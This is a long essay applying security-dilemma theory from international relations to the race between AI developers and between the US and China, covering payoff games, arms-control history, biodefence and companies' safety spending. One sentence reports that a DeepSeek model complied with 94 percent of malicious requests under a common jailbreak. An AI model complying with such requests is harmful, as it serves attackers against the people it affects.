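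A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes, has the same blind spot. It compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built railways to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. A British railway alone would give Britain "a considerable defensive advantage", while a Russian one alone would give Russia "a considerable offensive advantage". If both countries built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would lose only the money it had spent. The memorandum therefore favoured building, without mentioning the possibility that neither side would build.

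Governments that believe their own defensive justifications can become more suspicious of others. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told the Senate that the treaty creating NATO was aimed solely at armed aggression. He suggested that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the Biblical saying that the guilty flee "when no man pursueth". Jervis argues that a government that thinks its peaceful aims are obvious will take an objection to its weapons as a sign of aggression.

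### A game of restraint

Jervis compared peaceful states to the hunters in Rousseau's stag hunt. The hunters eat well if they all keep their places and trap the stag, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each hunter prefers the stag but has reason to chase the rabbit if he doubts that the others will stay.

A security seeker is a state that wants only to be safe, while a greedy state wants to expand even when it is already safe. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, prefers "greedy" to the usual "aggressive" or "expansionist" because those words also describe states that expand out of fear. Suppose two states must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to restrain themselves or race for arms. The payoffs below are made up.

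| What happens | Payoff to a security seeker | Payoff to a greedy state |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 3 | 3 |
| It races and the other restrains itself | 2 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It restrains itself and the other races | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the other state restrains itself. A security seeker expects 3p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from racing. Restraint is at least as good when 3p ≥ 1 + p, that is, when p ≥ 1/2. A greedy state also expects 3p from restraint, but 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p from racing. Racing always yields 1 more, so a greedy state races whatever it believes about the other state.

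Suppose a state caught unarmed risks conquest, so being exploited is worth −3 instead of 0. Restraint is then worth 3p − 3(1 − p), or 6p − 3, and the security seeker holds back only if p is at least 0.8. A state that put the chance of the other side's restraint at 70 percent would hold back in the first version and race in the second, even though its goals were the same. Below the threshold both types race, so an observer who sees a state racing learns nothing about its type.

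Two security seekers can both end up in this position. If each is 70 percent sure that the other is a security seeker, p can't be higher than 0.7, because greedy states never restrain themselves. In the second version, both will race and get 1 each instead of the 3 they could have had. In the first version, 70 percent is enough, but only if each also expects a peaceful neighbour to be calm enough to hold back. A state therefore has to convince its neighbour both that it is peaceful and that it isn't too frightened to act peacefully.

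States differ in how much they would lose if exploited. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor on the Continent to show his intentions, because as an island it could still stop him. Austria bordered strong powers and would by then have been in grave danger, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' internal affairs, which British leaders rejected. Jervis suggests that states can reduce the fear of exploitation through inspections or by dividing a large agreement into many small steps. If one side cheats on a small step, the other loses little and can stop there.

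The game leaves out Glaser's point that a security seeker facing a greedy rival may see expansion as a way to become safer. If the security seeker valued exploiting the other side at 3.5, it would race at every value of p, just as a greedy state does. Some of Glaser's colleagues in game theory objected that payoffs shouldn't change with the type of opponent. The game also has only one round. Over several rounds, a greedy state might hold back at first to make its neighbour less wary, so restraint would be weaker evidence of peaceful aims than it is here.

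### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on two conditions. One is whether it is easier to take territory or to hold it. The other is offence-defence distinguishability, or whether an observer can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence. Together they produce four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
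|---|---|---|
| **Observers can't tell the preparations apart** | Doubly dangerous. Security seekers buy the same weapons as aggressors and have reason to strike first. | The dilemma remains, but security seekers can often find policies that keep them all safe. |
| **Observers can tell the preparations apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Security seekers can arm differently from aggressors, whose preparations give some warning. | Doubly stable. Security seekers have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and aggressors reveal themselves by what they buy. |

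Jervis thought that most of history came closest to the top right of the table. Europe before 1914 was more like the top left, mainly because its leaders expected a short war that the attacker would win. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argued that if the leaders had understood the technology they already had, they would have been in the doubly stable world and could have rushed to their own trenches instead of into the enemy's territory.

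A defensive justification is easiest to believe in the bottom row, where a state can support its claim with what it buys. Even there, those purchases are imperfect evidence. A security seeker may want offensive weapons because defence is too expensive, because it may have to recover lost ground, or because it has promised to attack anyone who invades its ally. An aggressor also needs defences. Hitler built a line of forts in the west, and in 1936 his foreign minister predicted that the countries of Central Europe would change their foreign policies once they realised that France could not enter Germany.

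When two nuclear-armed states are each safe only because they could retaliate against the other's cities, a state that managed to shield its own cities could attack without fear. Some supporters of arms control therefore opposed missile defences around cities but accepted them around missile bases. A government might truthfully say that it was building a shield over its cities only to protect its people, and its rival would still have good reason to be alarmed.

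### Can a state prove that it is peaceful?

Offensive realists, most famously John Mearsheimer, think that states can't know one another's intentions, and that those intentions may change anyway. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, Rosato (2014) argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour reliably shows what it intends. In a chapter called *Against Optimism*, he disputes other ways of learning a state's intentions, including first-hand information, official declarations, and combining many weak clues. His book *Intentions in Great Power Politics* applies the argument to pairs of states that supposedly trusted each other, such as Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906. He finds that they too were acutely uncertain about each other's intentions and competed for security.

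Rosato's claim about uncertainty is easier to accept than the conclusion that competition will remain normal. In the game, a security seeker needs 50 percent confidence rather than certainty, or 80 percent if a mistake would be disastrous. If evidence can raise its confidence from 40 to 60 percent, a state like nineteenth-century Britain might change its policy, although a state like Austria might not.

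Defensive realists such as Glaser and Andrew Kydd believe that states can sometimes supply that evidence, and both joined the published reply to Rosato (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues 2015, *Correspondence*). Glaser had already found a mistake in the pessimistic reasoning Jervis described, in which states often can't infer motives from weapons and so tend to assume the worst. If a peaceful state and a greedy one would have built the same ships, the ships are not evidence of either motive.

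Kydd showed how mistrust can grow even among rational states. Suppose an observer thinks a state is equally likely to be greedy or a security seeker. The observer believes that a greedy state would certainly build up its arms, and that a security seeker would do so only if it felt threatened, which the observer thinks is 80 percent likely. After a build-up, the observer's belief that the state is greedy rises from 50 to 56 percent. The less the observer thinks a peaceful state has to fear, the more this belief rises. An observer who shared Acheson's certainty that peaceful states had nothing to fear would be certain that the state was greedy.

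To reverse this process, a security seeker has to do something that a greedy state would have to give up too much to copy. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, objects that such acts usually leave the security seeker more vulnerable to attack. For example, a state that has 80 divisions and needs 60 to hold its border could cut 20 and stay safe, but a greedy state with no immediate plans to attack might do that too. Cutting 40 would be far more convincing, but it would leave the state 20 divisions short if its neighbour turned out to be greedy.

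Montgomery adds that reassurance is no easier in the doubly stable world. When defence is much stronger than attack, even greedy states buy defensive weapons, so buying them proves little, and only a very large concession will reveal a state's motives. He finds reassurance easier only when observers can tell offence from defence and neither has the advantage. A state can then replace some of its tanks with fortifications, which reduces its ability to attack but leaves it about as safe as before. The difficulty of reassurance is a serious problem for defensive realism, but less serious than it first appears, because states can tolerate not knowing each other's motives when defence is so strong that nobody can conquer anybody. The problem is worst when attack is easy, because a state then most needs to know its neighbour's motives, and disarming to reveal its own is most dangerous.

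One of Montgomery's examples is Mikhail Gorbachev's arms policy. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. A Soviet attack on Western Europe would have needed tank divisions there, so a leader planning one would hardly have given them up. But *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis, 2001) describes a school of Cold War history according to which the United States answered Gorbachev's concessions by demanding more and more until the Soviet bloc, and then the Soviet Union, dissolved. If that account is right, a state can reassure its rival and still suffer great harm as a result.

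Randall Schweller objected to the dilemma on other grounds. He argued that if every state wanted only security, none would have anything to fear, so there would be no dilemma. According to Glaser, he also held that there is no dilemma when a greedy state does exist, presumably because its neighbours then have a sound reason to arm. Fear does require a possible aggressor, but in the game the suspicion of greed is enough. Two security seekers who each gave the other a 30 percent chance of being greedy raced in the costlier version, although neither was. Since leaders can't bind their successors, a state can also never completely rule out that its neighbour will become greedy later.

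Even open archives may not settle a state's motives. Jervis argued in 2001 that scholars need the documents because the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss, so behaviour alone is rarely enough, but he did not expect the documents to be conclusive. Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 look defensive if Nikita Khrushchev wanted to protect Cuba and his own country, but offensive if, as later research suggests, he wanted to put pressure on the American position in West Berlin. He may in turn have wanted that pressure in order to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany, which is a defensive aim. Whether the deployment counts as defensive therefore depends on how far back the historian traces his reasons.

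### The disarmament conference of 1932 to 1934

The League of Nations' disarmament conference in Geneva tried to write the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons into a treaty. If the delegates could agree which weapons were mainly useful for attack, states could ban those and keep the rest. President Roosevelt told the conference in 1933 that if all nations gave up the weapons that made a successful attack possible, their defences would "automatically" become impregnable.

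The delegates spent much of their time trying to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman active in the disarmament talks, thought this was hopeless, because whether a weapon was offensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at". The French foreign minister agreed that any weapon could serve either purpose, and said the only way to tell which was to look into the intentions of the country that owned it. This defeated the purpose of the classification, which was to let states judge one another by their weapons because they couldn't see one another's intentions.

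John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that there could be clear cases on either side even without a sharp line between them. He had some evidence for this. A committee of military experts reported that weapons that could not move under their own power, or could do so only after a long delay, could serve only to defend a state's own territory. Most delegations also agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially valuable to an attacker. Even so, in 1932 the Germans called France's forts offensive. Forts along a frontier can shelter an army that is about to cross it, but Germany also clearly stood to gain from a definition that counted against France.

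To judge whether a weapon is offensive, Jervis suggests asking who would still want it if the other side gave it up, which is a better test than asking how a state could use it. Tanks led the German attack on France in 1940, and a concentrated reserve of French tanks might have stopped it, so both countries had a use for them. But France needed tanks only because Germany had them, while Germany would have needed them anyway, because they were its only chance of breaking through the French lines. By this test, heavy tanks were offensive in that setting, although both armies could truthfully say they needed them.

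Hitler took Germany out of the conference in October 1933, and the talks faded away the following year. Critics of offence-defence theory say that nobody can sort weapons into offensive and defensive, and that states manipulate the balance between offence and defence to suit their own strategies (Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*). The conference supports the second criticism better than the first, because the delegates did agree on some weapons, but governments argued for the definitions that favoured them. A perfect definition would not have saved the talks either. By 1933 one of the main participants was a greedy state, as Schweller would emphasise, and it wanted the weapons precisely because they were good for attack. Britain treated Hitler as an insecure leader with limited grievances and tried to reassure him, which was the opposite of the mistake Jervis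 warned about in the case of NATO.

### Biodefence research

States did agree on a treaty for biological weapons, but what it prohibits depends on purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", rather than banning particular germs. The drafters had little alternative, since a laboratory developing an anthrax vaccine needs anthrax. They also created no inspection system. A state can therefore defend almost any small experiment by saying that it is protective, and the other members have no routine way to check.

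The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly through an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Fear probably contributed to it, though Soviet leaders may also have been greedy. Ken Alibek, one of the programme's senior scientists, later said he had believed that the United States was secretly doing the same.

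In September 2001 Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad reported in the New York Times that the United States had been running secret projects on germ weapons. The Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, without live agents, to learn how well it would spread germs. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from parts bought on the open market, to see whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed, and had made harmless bacteria there. The Pentagon also planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had genetically modified, to find out whether the American vaccine worked against it.

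Each project had a believable protective purpose, and no good evidence has emerged that the United States was preparing to use such weapons. But a state that wanted a biological arsenal would also need to know how well its bombs spread germs and which strains could defeat a vaccine. Jervis's test gives no clear answer either, because a purely defensive state would want this knowledge for as long as it feared that terrorists or a cheating rival might use it. American officials disagreed about whether the bomb was legal, because the convention separately bans weapons designed to deliver germs "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". One side could argue that a bomb built for a test had no hostile purpose, and the other that the ban covered any such bomb, whatever the reason for building it.

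Secrecy made it harder to believe that the research was protective, although there was also a protective reason for secrecy, since publishing the results could have shown an attacker where American defences were weak. Two months before the disclosures, the United States had rejected a draft inspection agreement, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk. Both arguments would also have suited a state with an illegal programme.

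Purpose becomes easier to judge as work gets larger. A few grams of anthrax are consistent with a vaccine study, but tonnes of it and machines for filling bombs are not. In December 1991 Alibek visited former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas, civilian laboratories occupied the old production plant. He later said the trip convinced him that the American weapons programme had ended. An inspector looking for a plant of that size can reach a fairly confident answer in a few days, but the projects disclosed in 2001 were so small that the same inspector could not have been sure of their purpose.

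## Do the realist critiques apply to AI developers?

The purpose of research on germs becomes clearer as the work gets larger. The size of an AI project reveals much less about its purpose, because a developer needs an enormous training run whether it wants a frontier model to study or to sell. In a short post, *Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas to Jervis’ Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Alex Ray asked whether AI developers are therefore caught in the same security dilemma as states.

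Ray treats capability as offence and safety as defence. Capability here is roughly the ability to take powerful actions with AI systems, and safety means that those systems pose no catastrophic threat. Offence has the advantage if organisations that invest disproportionately in capability gain strategically. Offence and defence look alike if outsiders can't tell how an organisation divides its effort between them, for example because both kinds of research use similar experiments. Ray thinks both conditions hold, which puts AI in the top left of Jervis's table, the doubly dangerous world.

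He found it hard to imagine the opposite case, in which safety brings the advantage. An organisation that merely seems careful can attract recruits, public support and partnerships. If observers could at least see who was pursuing capability, they would have some warning and could negotiate or respond in time.

Ray wrote that the analogy "feels weak", that it fits the original theory poorly in many ways, and that it wasn't a valuable strategic insight. One problem is that a country that builds only forts may be secure, because forts protect it from its neighbour's army. A company's safety research protects everyone, including competitors, from the company's own models, but leaves the company as exposed to its rivals' models as before. This difference is partly good news, since a developer that gives its safety methods to a rival becomes safer itself.

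### The realist case against a developer's word

Realist critiques can apply even when a developer is honest about its motives. Suppose Anthropic's leaders want a frontier model only to make AI safer. OpenAI will still lose customers to that model, and it can't be sure what Anthropic will do with a long lead. Even if OpenAI trusts the people now in charge, others may replace them. OpenAI's own board removed Altman in 2023, and he returned within days with a largely new board. A share sale also brings in owners who weren't chosen for their views on safety.

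Fear can also make a sincere developer act like a greedy one. Suppose a company thinks it would have a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence, an AI system far beyond human ability, and that a careless rival would have a 15 percent chance. The company can build one first if it tries. If it holds back, the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent multiplied by the chance that the rival succeeds. A company that cares only about avoiding catastrophe will therefore build the system if it thinks the rival has more than a two-thirds chance of success, and otherwise wait.

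Suppose a second company has the same beliefs but considers defeat by the rival as bad as the catastrophe. It will build the system if it puts the rival's chance of building it above 10 percent. The two companies act differently only when that chance is between 10 and 67 percent. With several rich developers at the frontier, both companies would probably put the chance above 67 percent, so both would race.

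### How companies differ from states

Realists start from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, but OpenAI and Anthropic are subject to US law. In Musk's lawsuit, a court made OpenAI's president answer questions about his private journal, which no court could do to a foreign minister. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to disable its newest models within days of their release. Governments can also fine companies and enforce their contracts, so a company can bind its future leaders in a way that a state can't.

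However, the American government has mostly chosen not to use this power to slow the race, and President Trump rejected the idea when Amodei raised it. The law can even make restraint harder. Unlike states, which may sign a treaty to limit their missiles, competitors that agree to delay their products may be breaking competition law.

Staff also move between AI companies, as they rarely do between hostile armies. Anthropic's founders, for instance, knew a good deal about what their former colleagues at OpenAI intended. This reduces the uncertainty that Rosato considers so hard to escape. But staff also bring technical knowledge, which shortens leads, and rumours. If OpenAI did rush out ChatGPT because its staff had heard about Claude, accurate information made the race worse.

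Companies can merge, sign contracts or leave the market. A state that stops defending itself may lose its independence, whereas a company that gives up can sell its assets and its staff can find other jobs. OpenAI once pledged to stop competing and assist a safer project, and it would be very surprising for a state to make such a promise about its army. A developer's claim that it must race to survive is therefore weaker than the same claim would have been from Austria in 1815. The developer can reply that it fears for humanity's survival rather than its own, but that is the frontier argument, which depends on how careless its rivals are. Anarchy alone doesn't establish that they are careless.

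The biggest difference between AI developers and states is profit. A company that sought only security could stop building frontier models. But investors pay for growth, so nearly every developer is partly greedy in the realist sense, meaning that it wants more than security. Schweller objects that a state with a greedy neighbour has a sound reason to arm. This fits OpenAI and Anthropic better than it fits many pairs of states, because they want each other's customers. If he is right about them, reassurance will do less good than a rule that limits every developer.

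### Where the comparison holds

AI developers in different countries have no common authority above them. For example, an American judge can't order the Chinese developer DeepSeek to hand over its notes.

Being ahead may also help a developer get further ahead, which would make second place more dangerous. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, says that more computing power lets a developer run more experiments and find better algorithms, and that frontier models will increasingly help build their successors. If so, a developer that waits to see what its rival intends may never catch up. The paper's figures suggest that the American lead has not yet grown in this way. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, yet it puts the American lead in models at "at least several months". It attributes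 the small gap to smuggling and other loopholes in the export controls, and to Chinese companies copying American models by training on their answers.

The same training run can serve safety or competition. This is the best-supported part of Ray's comparison. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are often functionally identical and deeply entangled. An inspector who could tell them apart would also see a state's military and economic secrets. Safety-motivated and competitive training are even harder to tell apart, since they may differ only in motive.

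Vaynman and Volpe think this can be changed. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel whose members would make military AI recognisable, for instance by running it on distinct hardware. Governments would reward complying companies with access to valuable markets. Developers could try something similar by keeping safety research on separate machines, but this would show only what the machines were doing, not why the company had trained the model.

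Competition also puts pressure on both careful and careless developers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers said they were getting far less time to study models before release. A short testing period is therefore poor evidence that a developer never cared about the results.

### Staying ahead of China

Developers also make a defensive argument directly about states. In its paper, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the Chinese Communist Party would use the most advanced systems for repression at home and military advantage abroad. It wants the United States and its allies to secure a 12-to-24-month lead by tightening export controls on chips and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models.

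Part of the argument is about safety. Anthropic expects that in a close race, American and Chinese companies would release models faster and with less testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It also considers Chinese developers less careful. Only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. In an American government test using a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but thinks they will go best while America is far ahead.

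Critics object that this ignores the security dilemma. A lead that protects Americans also leaves China exposed, and some Americans have openly said how they hope to use it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites Amodei's wish for democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. In a later essay, he favoured using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. The British officers who wanted a railway to Seistan made the same mistake when they judged their own project by its purpose but the other side's by its possible uses.

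There is already some sign of this reaction. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders, one Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun". Anthropic quotes this remark to show how far ahead America has moved, but it also shows how a programme meant for defence looked to one outsider.

The objection is weaker if China's government is greedy, because reassurance would then fail as it failed with Hitler. Evidence about its aims in AI is mixed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The latest five-year plan says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI, and the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power. Anthropic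 points to the tens of billions of dollars Beijing has put into chips and AI, and to the Chinese military's purchases of commercial models. Both accounts could be right, since a government may want AI for its factories and its army without trying to be the first to build superintelligence.

Transformer warns that talk of a race could be self-fulfilling. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the opening of the American government's new AI plan, which declared a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards.

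A purely competitive developer would also like the argument about China, because it handicaps foreign rivals and wins favours at home. OpenAI's proposals for that plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every request, including looser copyright rules on training data. In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions to keep up, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

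Anthropic has given up some revenue for its position. Tarun Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate on the company's behalf that it was the only frontier developer to refuse all customers with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. Giving up revenue is slightly better evidence than a speech, but the same policy also keeps Anthropic's models away from companies that might copy them.

Even if the argument is sound, it justifies a lead for democracies, not for any particular company. Anthropic could fall behind OpenAI without helping China. And if American developers were 18 months ahead of China, they could all spend six months on safety and still be a year ahead. A developer that wanted the lead for safety should support using some of it this way, and Amodei's call to pace the frontier is at least consistent with that. A developer that always considered the lead too short would look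 more like it was motivated by competition.

### Does anyone have to race?

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions of people who want America to race for superintelligence and argue that those assumptions count against racing. If the first state to build superintelligence could overpower every other, its rivals would have good reason to attack its data centres before it finished, or to steal the system. The state would lose its lead if it didn't keep the project safe from spies, but doing so would make an attack more likely. A system powerful enough to defeat any army would also be a catastrophe if its makers lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own democracy.

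Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, also called Rousseau's stag hunt, in which each side races only because it doubts that the other will hold back. The middle column below shows the made-up payoffs they use to illustrate it. The right-hand column is the same except for one number.

| What happens | Payoff in *The Manhattan Trap* | If being left behind is far worse |
|---|---|---|
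| Both hold back | 10 | 10 |
| It races and the other holds back | 2 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back and the other races | 0 | −10 |
| Confidence in the other's restraint needed to hold back | 11% | 58% |

With the original numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that inspection could be far from perfect and still work. But the result depends heavily on assuming that losing the race is barely worse than taking part in it. Someone who fears Chinese domination more than war or loss of control would choose numbers closer to those in the right-hand column, and would need much better inspection.

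Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could provide it. They agree that general AI arms control would probably fail because AI's civilian and military uses look so similar. But they argue that a superintelligence project would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see, and that nothing else in the economy would depend on the project until it succeeded. They concede that detection would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or train with far less computing power.

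The weak point is the claim that such a project could be distinguished from civilian work. In 2026 the companies that say they are trying to surpass human ability also sell chatbots and coding tools. Satellite images can show the building, but not whether the model inside is the next product or an attempt at superintelligence. Inspectors could avoid this problem by enforcing a limit on the size of any training run, so the treaty might work without anyone having to determine a developer's motive.

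The same logic can be applied to companies. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, covers rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI as well as between America and China. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The post shows when that is true of AI. Let q be the chance that the winner loses control of its system, W the value of winning with the system under control, and D the harm of losing control. A developer whose rival holds back gets 0 if it also holds back. If it builds, it can expect

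(1 − q)W − qD.

This is negative when q is greater than W/(W + D). Above that threshold the race is a stag hunt, and each side would stop if it could be sure the other would too. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. Amodei and Musk have both put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, so by their own estimates they might well be better off with a halt that everyone could verify.

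This gives observers a possible test. A competitive developer that valued winning twice as highly would have a threshold of 2/(2 + 9), or about 18 percent. If both developers put the risk at 15 percent, the safety-motivated one would accept a mutual halt it could trust and the competitive one would refuse. In practice, a developer that refused might believe the risk was lower. But a developer that publicly gives a high estimate and still refuses a halt with good verification should explain why.

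Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people may be racing even though the incentives don't make racing wise. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, when nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. A city in that position has no reason to want the biggest horse just because other cities are hurrying.

Grace thinks the distinction matters because developers use the race as an excuse, both for imposing great risks on other people and for not trying to coordinate with rivals. Both excuses hold only if going fast really is the best selfish choice. The physicist Max Tegmark describes a camp within AI safety whose members don't establish this. They say superintelligence is inevitable, so their own group, such as their company, had better build it.

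Even the people involved are unsure whether the incentives create a race. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security leaders for an OpenAI paper, *AI and International Security*, and found that none was confident of predicting how AI would change relations between states. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon doubts that AGI would let any state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, while Karl Mueller warns that leaders might attack merely because they believed it would. A developer can hold its own view, but it can't treat the race as settled fact when it asks others to accept the risks.

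### Promising restraint in advance

If one side gets far ahead, the others will want to know what it plans to do. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. They focus on governments, but the two main difficulties they identify apply almost unchanged to companies.

The power shift problem is that a promise that binds a state today may not bind it once AI has made it too strong for anyone to punish. The type shift problem is that leaders change, and even the same leaders may want different things once they have the power to take them. A developer that promises to use its lead responsibly likewise makes that promise while it still needs customers, staff and the government's goodwill.

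Patell and Guest also show why money already spent is poor evidence here. An aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a restrained one does, because trust gives it time to become unbeatable. It will therefore give up at least as much to seem harmless. In the earlier example, only the safety-motivated developer would give up $3 billion in sales for a reputation worth $2 billion. But the competitive developer would give up the sales too if that reputation let it build an unassailable lead worth $10 billion, and the sacrifice would then no longer distinguish them.

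They see more promise in having a state put up something valuable that it recovers only by keeping its word. For example, America might house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize them if America attacked anyone. They admit that this is far outside normal policy, and that a state with overwhelming power might take the chips back. A company could do something similar much more easily by placing shares or computing equipment with a trustee. A court could enforce the terms as long as courts remained stronger than the company.

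Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible or whether America would abuse it. In that case, several modest measures together might be enough to keep a rival from attacking. The same reasoning applies to companies. A developer deciding whether to slow down needs its confidence in its rivals to pass some threshold, which can happen without it learning what they truly want.

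### Which realist claims survive

The realist warning about future leaders applies to companies with little change. A developer's sincerity today is a poor guide to what its future leaders or new shareholders will do with a powerful model. The claim that fear makes actors with different motives behave alike also applies, and it is the critique most damaging to attempts to infer motives from conduct. A developer that is nearly certain its rivals will go ahead will train the next model whether it cares about safety or about winning.

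The realist claim that nobody can enforce a promise doesn't apply to companies in the same country, because their government can. A developer there that says it can't slow down alone should ask the government for a rule that binds both it and its competitors. If it lobbies against every such rule, it can no longer use the realist argument as an excuse. A company also can't claim that it must assume the worst to survive, since it can leave the market. Rosato's pessimism about learning others' intentions is also too strong for organisations whose staff move to competitors and whose records may be used as evidence in court.

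Most of the realist case still applies between American and Chinese developers, including the point that a defensive lead looks offensive to the other side. That does not make every increase in the lead defensive. A developer that relies on this argument should say how large a lead would be enough for it to slow down. Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months is at least one that others can hold it to.

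## What can outsiders inspect, and what do the disclosures show?

Outsiders have more reason to trust a developer's promise to slow down once its lead is long enough if they can check what it does with that lead. They could start with records of how much computing power and how many staff the company assigns to safety, what it publishes, and what it lobbies for, though most of these records are private.

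### Computing power and money

The best recent figure comes from Anthropic's own count. In one sample week in July 2026, safety received 6 percent of the computing power the company used for AI research and development (R&D), and 12 percent of the part used for AI-driven R&D, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Safety's share of the remaining R&D must therefore have been below 6 percent. It would have been 4.5 percent, for example, if AI-driven work took up a fifth of the total. A 6 percent share would meet the 5 percent minimum that the AI Futures Project suggested as a starting point for regulation, but not the 25 percent it gave as an example of a full requirement.

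Anthropic did not disclose its safety spending in its draft prospectus, but its reported expenses allow a rough ceiling to be calculated. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 (The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026)). If all of that had gone to R&D and the July week was typical, safety's 6 percent would have come to about $540 million. The actual figure is lower because much of the computing served customers.

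These shares depend on what the company counts as safety research, which is hard to separate from other research. A developer that used 100 units of computing power for research and called 6 of them safety could double its share by relabelling 6 units of training on human feedback as safety. A low share doesn't prove that a developer is indifferent to safety, because some safety research, such as interpretability work on small models, depends more on researchers' time than on computing power.

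In July 2023 OpenAI promised a much larger share to its new "superalignment" team, which was to work out how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves. The team would get 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, over four years. Its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team never came close to getting 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

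The promise was weaker than it sounded because it covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the team would get 20 units in total, which would be only 2 percent of the company's supply once it had grown to 1,000. OpenAI also published no schedule, so nobody could say after ten months that it was formally late. But if Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI refused even the team's early requests. That is fairly good evidence of its priorities at the time, because a company that wanted the work for its own sake could have provided the chips at little cost.

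### Staff, papers and lobbying

For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers' safety practices, the Future of Life Institute asked nine companies how many technical staff worked in their safety teams. Five companies returned the survey, but only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Its team works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. OpenAI listed eight teams and projects but not how many people were in them. Anthropic also named its teams without giving a number, in the same words it had used in its answer to the institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025).

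Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites a wider estimate from the film *The AI Doc*, that over 20,000 people are working on artificial general intelligence and under 200 are focused specifically on AI safety. The second number depends heavily on who counts as "focused specifically", and neither number helps compare companies.

Papers are easier to count because they are public. Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They judged which papers were relevant themselves instead of relying on the companies' labels. But a count gives a minor paper the same weight as a major discovery, and it leaves out whatever the companies keep private. For instance, several large developers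 share safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but very few details of how this works are public (*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*).

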